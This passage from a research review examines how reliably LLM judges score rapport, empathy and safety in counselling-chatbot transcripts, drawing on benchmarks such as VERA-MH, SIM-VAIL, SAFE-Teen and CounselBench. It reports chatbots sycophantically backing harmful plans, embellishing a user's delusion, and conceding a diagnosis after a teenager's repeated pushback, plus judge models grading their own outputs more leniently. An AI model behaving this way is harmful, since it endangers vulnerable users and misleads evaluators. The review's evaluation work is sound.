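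Some of CARE's mistakes show what a judge can miss. One client arrived late and left early, but the model inferred respect for the counsellor from the client's polite wording. Another client praised earlier counselling at the start of a session but then gave minimal replies. The model gave too much weight to the praise and missed the withdrawal.

A judge that agrees better with experts may not agree better with clients. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that judge models matched experts' ratings of empathy more closely than crowdworkers did. However, there was some evidence that crowdworkers' ratings were closer to how much empathy the people seeking support had perceived. The paper suggests that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have given generous ratings out of politeness.

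A rapport score may also predict recovery only weakly. If a judge's score is related to outcome only through the client's view of the alliance, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.37 for the bond and the meta-analytic correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome imply a correlation between score and outcome of about 0.10 (0.37 × 0.278).

In the 2024 study, GPT-4's alliance scores correlated with clients' own ratings of their well-being at about 0.30, three times as high, probably because transcripts reveal well-being directly. A client who has had a good week probably sounds more at ease with the counsellor, and a judge can detect that without measuring anything that will help the client later.

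### From human sessions to chatbot sessions

All these sessions had a human on both sides. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) notes that it is still an open question whether the alliance works the same way when a language model gives the support. Benchmarks such as MindEval usually replace the client with a model as well.

A simulated client has no felt bond to measure, but researchers can still get a rating because a language model will produce answers to any questionnaire. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) uses a model to answer questions about a simulated therapist, including whether the therapist seemed to understand "me". These answers may reasonably predict how a person with the same history would react. To test this, a team would have to let people with such histories talk to the same chatbot and compare their ratings with the simulated ones. Until then,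 the simulated client's ratings are scores from a second AI judge, even though the questionnaire is worded in the first person.

Judges also seem to have more trouble with empathy in generated dialogue than Chen and colleagues' results suggest. *StoryMI* (2026) generated therapy dialogues with several language models working together. Correlations between judges and human raters were below 0.10 in absolute value for empathy, compared with 0.33 for the depth of the conversation and 0.36 for its progress. The low correlations for empathy could arise if all the dialogues were about equally empathetic. Noisy human ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges did just as badly on adherence to the therapeutic method, on which the human raters agreed well.

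Even when judges and experts rank AI replies similarly, the judges tend to give higher scores, as GPT-4o did for empathy in MentalAlign-70k. In *Mind Companion* (2026), people with varying knowledge of acceptance and commitment therapy rated ten pairs of replies. They gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the judge gave it 6.65, but both ranked the systems in the same order.

Outside readers often prefer fluent replies too. In a 2023 study described by Quartz, health professionals compared physicians' answers on a public forum with ChatGPT's. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. The median length was 211 words for ChatGPT's answers and 52 for the physicians'. The patients did not rate the answers, and each exchange had only one answer, so the study could not show whether patients came to trust whoever answered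 them.

Readers and judges can also agree well on empathy overall while disagreeing about close cases. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose the more empathic conversation in each pair, and the resulting ranking of 150 conversations correlated with the judge's at 0.85. The researchers had picked conversations from the whole range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. When the judge's scores for two conversations were one point apart, people preferred the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

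In the available ratings, users felt about as close to a chatbot based on a language model as to an older, scripted one. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* reports average bond scores of 3.7 for women and 3.9 for men who used Clare, which is based on a language model. Users of Woebot, a scripted chatbot, had given it an average of 3.8 on the same five-point scale. A judge reading the transcripts would probably see a much larger difference in empathy. The similar scores are only a hint that fluent empathy does not create a bond, because the two groups of users may have differed in many ways.

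### What the chatbots' users report

The best evidence that users' ratings of a chatbot are meaningful comes from *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, a chatbot trained for mental health support. After six weeks, users rated the alliance at 3.96 out of 5 on average and the bond at 4.09. Their ratings in week 2 predicted improvement by week 6, accounting for about 9% of the variation in improvement for depression and 11% for anxiety, close to the 8% for human therapy.

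The study had no control group, and three of its five authors are current or former employees of the company that makes Ash. Users who disliked the chatbot may have left before rating it in week 6. As in human therapy, improvement by week 2 may have led people to rate the alliance higher.

Hull and colleagues also report a judge's scores for Ash, but those scores come from conversations with simulated users in SIM-VAIL, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots reinforce harmful beliefs. The users rated different conversations, so their ratings cannot be correlated with the judge's scores.

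An automated analysis of the real transcripts found empathic validation in 97.1% of the segments it examined. Yet users' alliance ratings varied considerably, with a standard deviation of almost one point, and 57.2% of participants were in the group that did not respond to treatment. A judge whose rubric mainly rewards validation would score nearly every session similarly and could not distinguish users who felt a strong bond from those who felt a weak one.

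Some of the variation in rapport comes from the users. Lonelier users of Clare had a stronger bond with it, and those with more symptoms had a stronger alliance. Two people could receive much the same replies and become attached to different degrees. A judge could take loneliness into account only if the user had mentioned it.

Users' ratings also have weaknesses. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025), family caregivers tried four versions of a chatbot, and their ratings of empathy and alliance did not differ significantly between versions. Alliance ratings also had no significant correlation with the number of words per turn. The study was small, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that users bond more with a chatbot that writes more.

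*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used a language model to score empathy in 237 exercise-coaching conversations and compared the scores with users' reports of how confident they felt, whether they intended to follow the advice and how useful they found it. The researchers concluded that users may struggle to distinguish levels of empathy but still benefit from more of it. If that also holds in counselling, a judge could detect something helpful that users' ratings miss. However, exercise coaching is less emotionally demanding than counselling, and the study measured empathy, not the alliance.

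Teams could also check rapport scores against whether users come back. In the survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people who rated their alliance with a chatbot higher used chatbots more often, with a rank correlation of 0.26. People may return because they feel understood, or they may feel closer to a chatbot because they use it often. Frequent use can also be a sign of dependence, so return visits don't prove good rapport. None of the chatbot studies described here tests whether a judge's rapport score predicts return visits or dependence.

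A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Users would complete the client form after each session, and judges would score the transcripts without seeing the forms. The researchers would then check whether the judges gave higher scores to the sessions each user rated higher. Comparing each user's sessions only with one another would keep judges from seeming accurate just because they recognise people who are generally satisfied. Later measures of symptoms and dependence would show whether the judges' scores predict anything beyond the user's immediate reaction.

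Hull's team had alliance ratings and transcripts from 286 consenting participants, but the transcripts are too sensitive to publish. Outside teams could start with *SENSE-7* (2025), a dataset of 695 conversations in which users rated the AI's empathy. It would be a modest start because the 109 participants included many technology workers and the models were from GPT-4's generation.

### When rapport comes from harmful agreement

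Suppose the woman returns the next evening and tells the chatbot her sister has always been selfish. The chatbot agrees, says she deserves better, and supports her plan to stop answering her family's messages. The woman replies that nobody else understands her like this.

A judge using the observer form would find plenty of evidence that she trusts the chatbot and feels appreciated. It would also give high scores for goals and tasks, because she and the chatbot agree about what the problem is and what she should do. The inventory measures whether two parties agree on a goal, not whether the goal is good for the client.

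Her own ratings might be just as high, so even a judge that predicted clients' ratings perfectly could give the session a high score. Quartz reports experiments in which 11 leading models backed users 49% more often than people did, even when the users described something dishonest or harmful. A single agreeable answer left people more certain that they were right and less willing to admit their part in a conflict. That could make it harder for the woman to repair the relationship whose loss led her to the chatbot.

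A counsellor can disagree with a client and still keep rapport. When Li and colleagues applied CARE to 300 further counselling sessions, it predicted a stronger alliance where clients responded well to being challenged, and a weaker one where they responded negatively to supportive remarks. These are predictions, not clients' ratings, so they may partly reflect what CARE learned to score highly. They are consistent with the common clinical view that a good relationship can survive difficult questions.

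A rubric can partly account for this. In MindEval, Pombal and colleagues score how well a chatbot maintains the alliance. The lowest score is for a chatbot that fosters dependency or ignores signs of a rupture, and the highest requires it to repair ruptures and protect the client against dependency. A judge following this rubric would have reason to mark down the woman's second session. But MindEval's simulated clients are agreeable and seldom give a chatbot any ruptures to repair.

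It is probably better to score the bond and harmful agreement separately, much as *FIGS* separates acknowledging feelings from sycophancy. A high bond score would then be a good sign only when the score for harmful agreement was low. Clinicians most need to read the sessions that score high on both, because neither the client nor a judge of rapport is likely to flag them.

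## What the scores show about safety

Most conversations with a counselling chatbot contain nothing dangerous, so the dangerous ones are hard to count. A judge's sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe conversations that it passes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe, and a judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It would flag 16 unsafe conversations and 49 safe ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

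| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the conversation | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge passes the conversation | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| **Total** | **20** | **980** | **1,000** |

The judge classifies 947 of 1,000 conversations correctly (94.7%), but it flags 6.5% as unsafe when only 2% are. A clinician who read the 65 flagged conversations would find that only about a quarter were unsafe, and would not see the four unsafe conversations that the judge missed. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that passed every conversation would be 98% accurate.

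False alarms also make chatbots look more alike than they are. If another chatbot were unsafe in 4% of its conversations, the same judge would flag 8.0% of all its conversations. Readers comparing 6.5% with 8.0% might not guess that the second chatbot was unsafe twice as often as the first.

### Correcting the count

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the estimate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsafe conversations, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The share that the judge flags is

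$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi),$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015/0.75, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled.

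The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. If it were 94% instead of 95%, the same 6.5% would be corrected to 0.7%, and if it were 96%, to 3.3%. At 93%, the formula gives a negative number. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less: sensitivities of 70% and 90% would give 2.3% and 1.8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, also finds that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare.

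Clinicians would have to label about 1,800 safe conversations to estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point. They would need about 60 unsafe conversations to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, and finding those at random would mean reading around 3,000 conversations. Teams usually avoid this search by selecting or writing unsafe examples. But those examples may be easier for a judge to detect than naturally occurring ones, and if they are, the correction will be wrong.

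The judge's error rates may also differ between chatbots. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. This is doubtful in counselling, because judges do poorly on harmful replies written in a supportive tone, and some chatbots write more warmly than others. The correction also becomes unstable when a judge is little better than guessing, because its denominator is then close to zero.

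Even a perfect safety score is weak evidence of safety if the judge misses most unsafe conversations. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If a judge that detects 20% of unsafe conversations read ten of them, it would have about a one in ten chance of missing them all.

### Four claims behind a safety score

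Sensitivity and specificity describe only how well a judge finds the faults in its rubric. To conclude from a good score that a chatbot is safe for the public, a team has to make four separate claims:

- The judge detects the faults on its list.
- The list covers the harms that matter.
- The test scenarios give the chatbot a real opportunity to cause those harms.
- The score predicts harm to real users.

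Any of these four claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a judge that gave full marks to the conversation about the woman's sister could have applied an incomplete rubric perfectly. Researchers have tested one claim, that judges detect listed faults, far more than the other three.

### Detecting failures in suicide risk

Some of the best evidence on detection comes from VERA-MH, a public benchmark for how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested it on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The rubric has five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. On each dimension, a rater chooses "best practice", "high potential for harm"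 or a middle rating for flawed replies that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Raters can also choose "not relevant" if the user shows no sign of risk. A single serious fault is enough for the worst rating, even if the chatbot's other replies are supportive.

Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. The main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with their consensus at 0.81, and the three other judges did so at 0.77 to 0.82. When the researchers added GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, which suggests that it was about as good as one of the clinicians. Its 0.81 agreement with the consensus doesn't show that it was better than a clinician, because a consensus is easier to match than an individual.

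These figures cover all the rating categories. For "high potential for harm" alone, sensitivity ranged from 77% to 85%, so the judges missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 cases. GPT-4o also gave this rating in 53 of the 868 comparisons where a clinician had chosen one of the two milder ratings, a false alarm rate of about 6%. These error rates are close to those in the opening example, but they apply to a single dimension, and a safe conversation rated on five dimensions has five chances of a false alarm.

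The high share of harmful behaviour in this test makes such errors easy to overlook. About 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm". At that rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94% would report 23.8%, because its misses and false alarms almost cancel out. If the true rate were 2%, the same judge would report 7.5%. A judge that estimates the rate of harm accurately on a benchmark with many risky conversations can therefore greatly overestimate it in ordinary ones.

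The judge was also much better at detecting some faults than others. The most common serious fault was failing to establish whether the user had suicidal thoughts or was in danger, as happened in the woman's conversation. The clinicians gave the worst rating for this 53% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 50% of the time. But the clinicians gave the worst rating for diagnosing the user 10% of the time, while GPT-4o did so in only one of the 90 conversations. A team could not tell from the overall alpha of 0.81 that the judge hardly ever penalised this behaviour.

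All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind much of the research. They were two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists, with 8 to 21 years of experience. They trained together on the rubric and received feedback between rounds. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared workplace may have raised their agreement. Psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed much less, so clinicians elsewhere might not reproduce the 0.77. Even the Spring Health clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. Of their 229 disagreements, 63 were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the most common type, probably because one item can move a rating from the top of the scale to the bottom.

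### Four checks of the SIM-VAIL judge

VERA-MH concerns a crisis, whereas SIM-VAIL, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tests for harm that can build gradually, as when a chatbot keeps reassuring someone who seeks reassurance compulsively because of their condition. The benchmark has 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with one of six intentions, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, trying to provoke unsafe replies, which produced 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and Sonnet scored the individual exchanges.

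The researchers checked the scores in four ways. In one, GPT-5.2 rescored every conversation, and its scores for concerning behaviour correlated with Opus's at 0.91. This shows that the results depend little on which of the two models is the judge, though both could make the same error. In another, the researchers compared the three runs for each pairing of profile and chatbot. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of three. These values are good evidence that the scores are repeatable, but not that they are accurate.

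For the third check, Grok-4 was instructed to write replies that would score either 1 or 10 on a given risk. The judge scored the high-risk reply above the low-risk one in about 98% of possible pairs. This was an easy test, because it left out the middle of the scale and the instructions to Grok-4 contained the judge's own descriptions of the risks. The result does at least show that the judge can recognise blatant examples.

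The comparison with clinicians is more informative. Twenty-seven doctors gave 488 ratings of single exchanges, without seeing the judge's scores or the chatbot's name. The judge's scores correlated with an individual doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' scores correlated at 0.41. Both figures compare individual raters, which is fairer than comparing with an average. But the doctors' agreement with each other is a low standard, since a judge that perfectly measured what their ratings had in common would correlate with one doctor at about √0.41, or 0.64.

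The judge's lead of 0.08 may also come partly from how the researchers chose the exchanges. They selected similar numbers from each of the judge's ten score levels, so its scores were probably more spread out than in a random sample. A wider spread tends to raise the judge's correlation with the doctors more than the doctors' correlation with one another.

Twenty-four of the doctors practised in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. Seventeen did not give a specialty, and the rest were six general practitioners, three non-specialist doctors and one anaesthetist. Each saw only one user message and the chatbot's reply, even though SIM-VAIL is meant to detect harm that accumulates over many turns. A single psychiatrist provided the human reference for whole conversations, scoring a third of them and agreeing with the judge at 0.73. This psychiatrist was one of the paper's authors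 and had helped write the user profiles.

In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02. Because Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the conversations, the researchers tested Sonnet again with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.90, still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original test. The researchers conclude from this that using Anthropic models did not cause Sonnet's lead.

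That conclusion is too strong, because the check changed both roles at once and tested only one chatbot. A more demanding simulated user, a stricter judge or both could have raised the score. The other eight chatbots might also have scored differently with GPT-5 in both roles, so 1.90 and 3.02 are not directly comparable. A better check would change one role at a time and retest at least the leading chatbots.

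The rescoring by GPT-5.2 is stronger evidence about the judge because it covered all nine chatbots and used the same conversations. It showed no general leniency towards a judge's own model family. But when four of the graded chatbots served as judges, they gave their own conversations lower risk scores than the other judges did. In the main results, no graded chatbot judged whole conversations, but Sonnet scored the single exchanges, including its own.

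### When most criteria do not apply

High agreement can also come from criteria that don't apply to a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 chatbot configurations in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. Its rubric has 22 criteria, on subjects from self-harm and medication to emotional dependence, and most don't apply to any given conversation.

Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three independent reviewers for each. At least two of the three agreed on 612 conversation-criterion pairs, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched that majority on 91% of them. Alpha was only 0.63 because most pairs were rated "does not apply", a category on which two raters would often agree by chance. On the 58 pairs where both the majority and the judge rated the chatbot's response, alpha was 0.66.

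The 58 pairs average fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on suicide, psychosis or any other single criterion. They also leave out every case in which the clinicians saw a fault but the judge decided that the criterion did not apply. This is probably how a judge would miss a veiled hint of suicidal thoughts, so the alpha of 0.66 could look reassuring even if such misses were common. Alpha among the clinicians was 0.55, partly because they disagreed about when a criterion applied.

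Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the graded chatbots. Mock and colleagues had chosen it over GPT-6.1 Sol based on the same 30 conversations, so its agreement on new conversations may be somewhat lower.

The scoring rule can magnify the judge's mistakes. Each scenario has about nine versions, which differ in how the teenager responds, and a chatbot fails a criterion if it fails in any version to which the criterion applies. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of good responses and its errors were independent, it would fail 37% of the scenarios in which the chatbot responded well all nine times. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the versions are similar and some criteria apply to only a few of them.

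The failure rate was 43.3% without a special prompt and 24.9% when a prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and asked it to put safety first. If the judge made similar errors in both conditions, the improvement is more trustworthy than either rate.

### Faults that judges overlook

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less favourable picture of judges. In the study, 100 mental health professionals rated answers to 100 real questions from a public counselling forum. GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human therapists had each answered every question, and five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. Nine judge models then graded the same answers.

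The toxicity criterion, for the professionals, included stigmatising and dismissive language. All nine judges gave the lowest toxicity scores throughout, even to answers that professionals had flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers asked the judges to copy out any toxic or incorrect sentences. Most judges found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked, though some did better at finding medical advice.

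The wording of the rubric may explain part of the difference from VERA-MH. The *CounselBench* judges rated how toxic each response was on a scale from 1 to 5, with little description of what that meant. A model could reasonably look for insults and overlook a dismissive remark. VERA-MH's judges, by contrast, worked through the same 30 specific items as the clinicians.

But clearer definitions did not solve the problem in the second part of the study. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions to provoke six faults, such as recommending a drug or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered them, and five other practitioners marked whether each answer contained the fault. Eight judges received a definition and an example of each fault, but the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of only 0.50. F1 combines a judge's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct, and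 a perfect score is 1. Accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a judge, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest accuracy, 74%, but the second-lowest F1, 0.41.

The judges graded single answers, and many of these judges are now old, so the results are weak evidence about how a current model would grade a whole conversation. They do show that a judge with apparently sensible instructions can miss faults that several professionals agree on, which is a good reason to test each new judge and rubric together.

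The psychosis study by Reese and colleagues found that the best single judge did about as well as a vote of three. It also found that the judges detected some faults much better than others. The researchers had Claude rewrite case descriptions from the clinical literature as messages to a chatbot, and four models answered 16 such messages. The panel agreed almost perfectly with the human raters (kappa 0.97) on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but far less (kappa 0.34) on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion.

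A missing referral is easy to check, but a response that embellishes a delusion can be more dangerous. In one example, a user believed that hostile forces were trying to kill them and take their powers. Llama advised the user to create a protective barrier, which it suggested could be physical or metaphysical, depending on the nature of the powers. The judges were unreliable on this kind of fault, which the average kappa of about 0.75 does not show.

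The human raters had no clinical training, although psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop the criteria. Clinicians might have distinguished sympathy from embellishment differently. The kappa for each criterion is also imprecise because there were only 64 replies.

### Whether the list covers the harms

Researchers usually consult experts to support their lists of faults. For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues drew on clinical guidelines and on comments from clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. Twelve clinicians contributed to SAFE-Teen, and its criteria went through 11 rounds of review. This consultation makes it likely that most of the listed behaviours matter, but the lists could still omit important ones.

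Experts disagree about which responses count as faults. VERA-MH counts evidence-based coping strategies as best practice. In *CounselBench*, professionals flagged some suggestions to use therapy techniques, including mindfulness, as advice that only a licensed professional should give. They found such advice in 85% of GPT-5's answers to questions designed to provoke it. The psychosis study counts any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault. A chatbot that taught an anxious user a breathing exercise could therefore gain credit under one rubric and lose it under another.

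Benchmarks also differ on whether a chatbot should question a delusion. SIM-VAIL penalises chatbots that play along with delusional beliefs, but the psychosis study has a criterion against challenging them. The study also cites clinical guidance that recommends helping patients re-evaluate their beliefs, which a chatbot could hardly do without questioning them in some way. Some of these differences are reasonable, because what helps one person may harm another. But they mean "safe" has no common meaning across benchmarks, so a team should publish its criteria alongside the score.

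Adding items does not necessarily widen the coverage. In SIM-VAIL, a single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation in the 13 risk scores. One possible explanation is that chatbots that do one harmful thing often do others as well. Alternatively, a judge's negative overall impression of a conversation may worsen every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Clinicians could help separate these explanations by having different people score different risks in the same conversation.

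Researchers could better test coverage by collecting complaints and clinical reports involving chatbots and asking clinicians who had not seen the rubric to describe what went wrong in each. The share of those faults that the rubric includes would roughly measure its coverage. None of these studies reports such a test.

By design, the tested version of VERA-MH covers only suicide risk and includes no users under 18, so a high score is not evidence about eating disorders, delusions or teenagers.

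### When the test never presents a crisis

Even with a complete list and an excellent judge, a test cannot show how a chatbot handles a dangerous situation if that situation never arises. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a GPT-4o chatbot for behavioural activation, a therapy that helps depressed people plan rewarding activities. GPT-4o also played the young people in 48 sessions. Ten human experts, all psychotherapists or advanced trainees, rated the sessions.

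The chatbot's messages scored 5.90 out of 6 for safety, and 44 of the 48 sessions received the maximum. The chatbot had instructions to refer users to emergency services if they disclosed suicidal thoughts. But no simulated user explicitly disclosed any, so it never had to follow those instructions.

The profiles of the severely depressed users included suicidal thoughts. One described a 29-year-old woman who had lost her job and sometimes considered ending her life, with instructions to answer the chatbot's questions in detail. A human client might also keep such thoughts private, so the simulated users' silence about them was not necessarily unrealistic, but it left the team with no evidence about how the chatbot would handle a disclosure. The experts rated the simulated users at only 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty and 2.75 for authenticity, and criticised them for accepting suggestions too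 readily.

The experts may have been right that the messages they read were safe, and an AI judge that agreed with them perfectly would have given the same score. But treating 5.90 as a rating of crisis safety would be a mistake. Even if ten sessions had included a disclosure and the chatbot had handled them all well, its true failure rate could still have been about 26%.

Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend scripts that move from vague hopelessness to an explicit disclosure, with the expected response defined in advance. Benchmarks should also report how many conversations gave the chatbot an opportunity to fail. SAFE-Teen does this for some results. Without the special prompt, for example, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 225 of the 435 cases where the criterion applied.

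Small changes in the user's behaviour can reveal faults that a cooperative user would not. In SAFE-Teen, the researchers copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot set a limit and continued it with different replies from the teenager. When the teenager pushed back instead of accepting the limit, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points for mental health diagnosis and by 9.7 for medication advice. In one conversation, a 16-year-old asked repeatedly about post-traumatic stress disorder. A test that ended after the chatbot's first refusal would have recorded a success, but after saying several times that it couldn't tell, the chatbot agreed that the teenager probably had the disorder.

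SIM-VAIL also found that safety scores depended on the scenario. Chatbots scored significantly worse with vulnerable users than with psychologically healthy users who had the same six intentions. Risk also rose as conversations continued, especially for users with mania or psychosis. These results support testing chatbots in long conversations with difficult users, but they don't show how often such conversations occur. Because the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure, the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail with the public.

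The evidence on VERA-MH's scenarios is mixed. Clinicians rated the simulated users' overall presentation as mostly realistic, with a median of 4 out of 5, but rated their way of communicating lower, with a median of 3. The simulated users tended to repeat themselves. The clinicians' estimates of suicide risk matched the intended level in 72% of cases, and most of the estimates that didn't match were too low.

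The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level much less often for how openly users spoke about their thoughts. Only 36.5% agreed, although most of the others were one level away. People often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them, and a chatbot is more likely to miss a hint. If simulated users meant to be guarded speak plainly, the benchmark will be easier than its designers intended. The judge also agreed more closely with clinicians when users were open, though the groups were small, so guarded users may be harder for both the chatbot and the judge.

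### From the score to real harm

These studies provide no direct evidence that a better safety score means less harm to real users. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations and outcomes. The SIM-VAIL researchers designed their benchmark to compare models and warn against using it to predict what will happen to an individual. They also tested the models directly, without the extra safeguards, memory and instructions that a consumer product may add.

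It is still reasonable to prefer a chatbot that asks about suicide to one that ignores a warning sign. Clinical experience supports many of the listed behaviours, and some faults, such as supplying information about methods, are dangerous enough to fix without waiting for outcome data. But we don't know how much difference a given improvement makes. Halving a failure rate might prevent many injuries or mostly remove replies that users would have ignored.

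A study of outcomes would have to be large. Suppose 1% of users came to serious harm after a safe conversation and 2% after an unsafe one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 2,300 users in each group. If only 2% of users had an unsafe conversation, researchers would have to recruit around 115,000 people to fill the unsafe group. Studying more common outcomes, such as contacting a doctor or a crisis line, would require fewer participants.

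In such a study, researchers could also mistake harm caused by the user's condition for harm caused by the chatbot. People already in danger are more likely to have conversations where a chatbot can make a serious mistake, and more likely to come to harm whatever it replies. Random assignment would solve this, but researchers could not ethically assign people to a chatbot they believed to be unsafe. A company could instead release a version with a better safety score to randomly chosen users first, and compare their later behavior with that of users on the existing version.

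## What another team needs to reproduce a result

Suppose researchers report that chatbot A averages 3.8 on a counselling benchmark and chatbot B averages 3.5. A second team could check these scores in a week or two, whereas a study of harm to real users would take years. The team could check them in three ways, each reusing less of the original study than the one before.

| Check | What the second team keeps | What can change the result |
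|---|---|---|
| Re-score the transcripts | Transcripts, judge model, rubric | Random variation in the judge's output, prompt wording, reasoning settings, updates to the judge |
| Regenerate the conversations | Chatbots, client profiles, prompts, judge | All of the above, plus random variation in what the chatbot and the client write and updates to either model |
| Test the conclusion afresh | Only the claim that A is better than B | All of the above, plus the choice of judge, rubric, client model and client profiles |

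A result can pass one reproducibility check and fail another. The judge might give the 50 original transcripts almost the same scores a second time, but B might score higher than A in 50 new sessions. Or the original scores may be impossible to reproduce because the developer has retired the judge, even though every other judge still ranks A above B.

Most readers care about the last check because they want to know which chatbot is better, not how one model rated 50 transcripts. But if the ranking reverses with new judges and new clients, the cause is hard to find unless someone has also done the two narrower checks.

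### Eighteen Japanese sessions, scored again

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Counseling in Japanese*, compared three judge models with human experts. In June and July 2026 they gave the same transcripts to four newer judges, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and reported the results in an August revision of the study.

The 18 sessions date from 12 April 2024. Claude 3 Opus played six clients with problems at work, one man and one woman from each of three age groups (20s, 40s and 60s). Each client had one session with each of three AI counsellors. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with a one-sentence prompt to be supportive and encouraging. The second was GPT-4 Turbo with a structured prompt to reflect the client's words back twice before each question and to avoid advice. The third was Claude 3 Opus with the same structured prompt.

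Fifteen experts rated the sessions, and eleven of them had at least ten years of counselling experience. Eight to ten experts rated each session on five measures, using a scale from 1 to 5 with half points. Four measures come from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor helps clients voice their own reasons for change. They cover how well the counsellor encourages this "change talk" and softens the client's arguments against change ("sustain talk"), as well as partnership and empathy. The fifth measure is overall quality.

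In the study mentioned earlier that kept its code names fixed, the experts saw the counsellors only as Moon, Star and Sun, in random order. Star was always GPT-4 Turbo with the one-sentence prompt. Five experts rated the sessions of all six clients, so they could form an opinion of Star and carry it over to the next client.

Each judge scored every session three times on every measure, which makes 1,080 scores. The table gives the range across the four judges. The reliability figures are intraclass correlations for absolute agreement.

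| Measure | Reliability of one judge run | Reliability of one expert | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | 0.85–0.96 | 0.20 | −0.08 to +0.83 |
| Softening sustain talk | 0.33–0.66 | 0.03 | +0.93 to +1.50 |
| Partnership | 0.90–0.95 | 0.26 | −0.02 to +0.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.93 | 0.20 | +0.42 to +0.99 |
| Overall quality | 0.51–0.82 | 0.25 | +1.17 to +1.93 |

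A judge's run-to-run reliability was a poor guide to its agreement with the experts. Gemini's partnership scores had a reliability of 0.95 but differed from the experts' average by 0.92 points in a typical session. Opus's partnership scores were slightly less reliable, at 0.90, but differed by only 0.21 points.

A low intraclass correlation can also mislead, because it can result from scores that hardly differ between sessions, as with the safety scores in MentalAlign-70k. Opus had the lowest figure, 0.33, for sustain talk, yet it gave one of the three counsellors exactly 4 in all 18 ratings. Also reporting the typical difference between runs, in points, would prevent this confusion.

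All four judges overrated overall quality by more than a point. Random error in the experts' ratings cannot explain this gap, because it would largely cancel out over 18 sessions. The judges' high scores for sustain talk are easier to explain. The rubric gives a 4 to a counsellor who typically avoids emphasising the client's arguments against change, and the simulated clients hardly ever made such arguments, so a counsellor could earn that score without having to respond to any.

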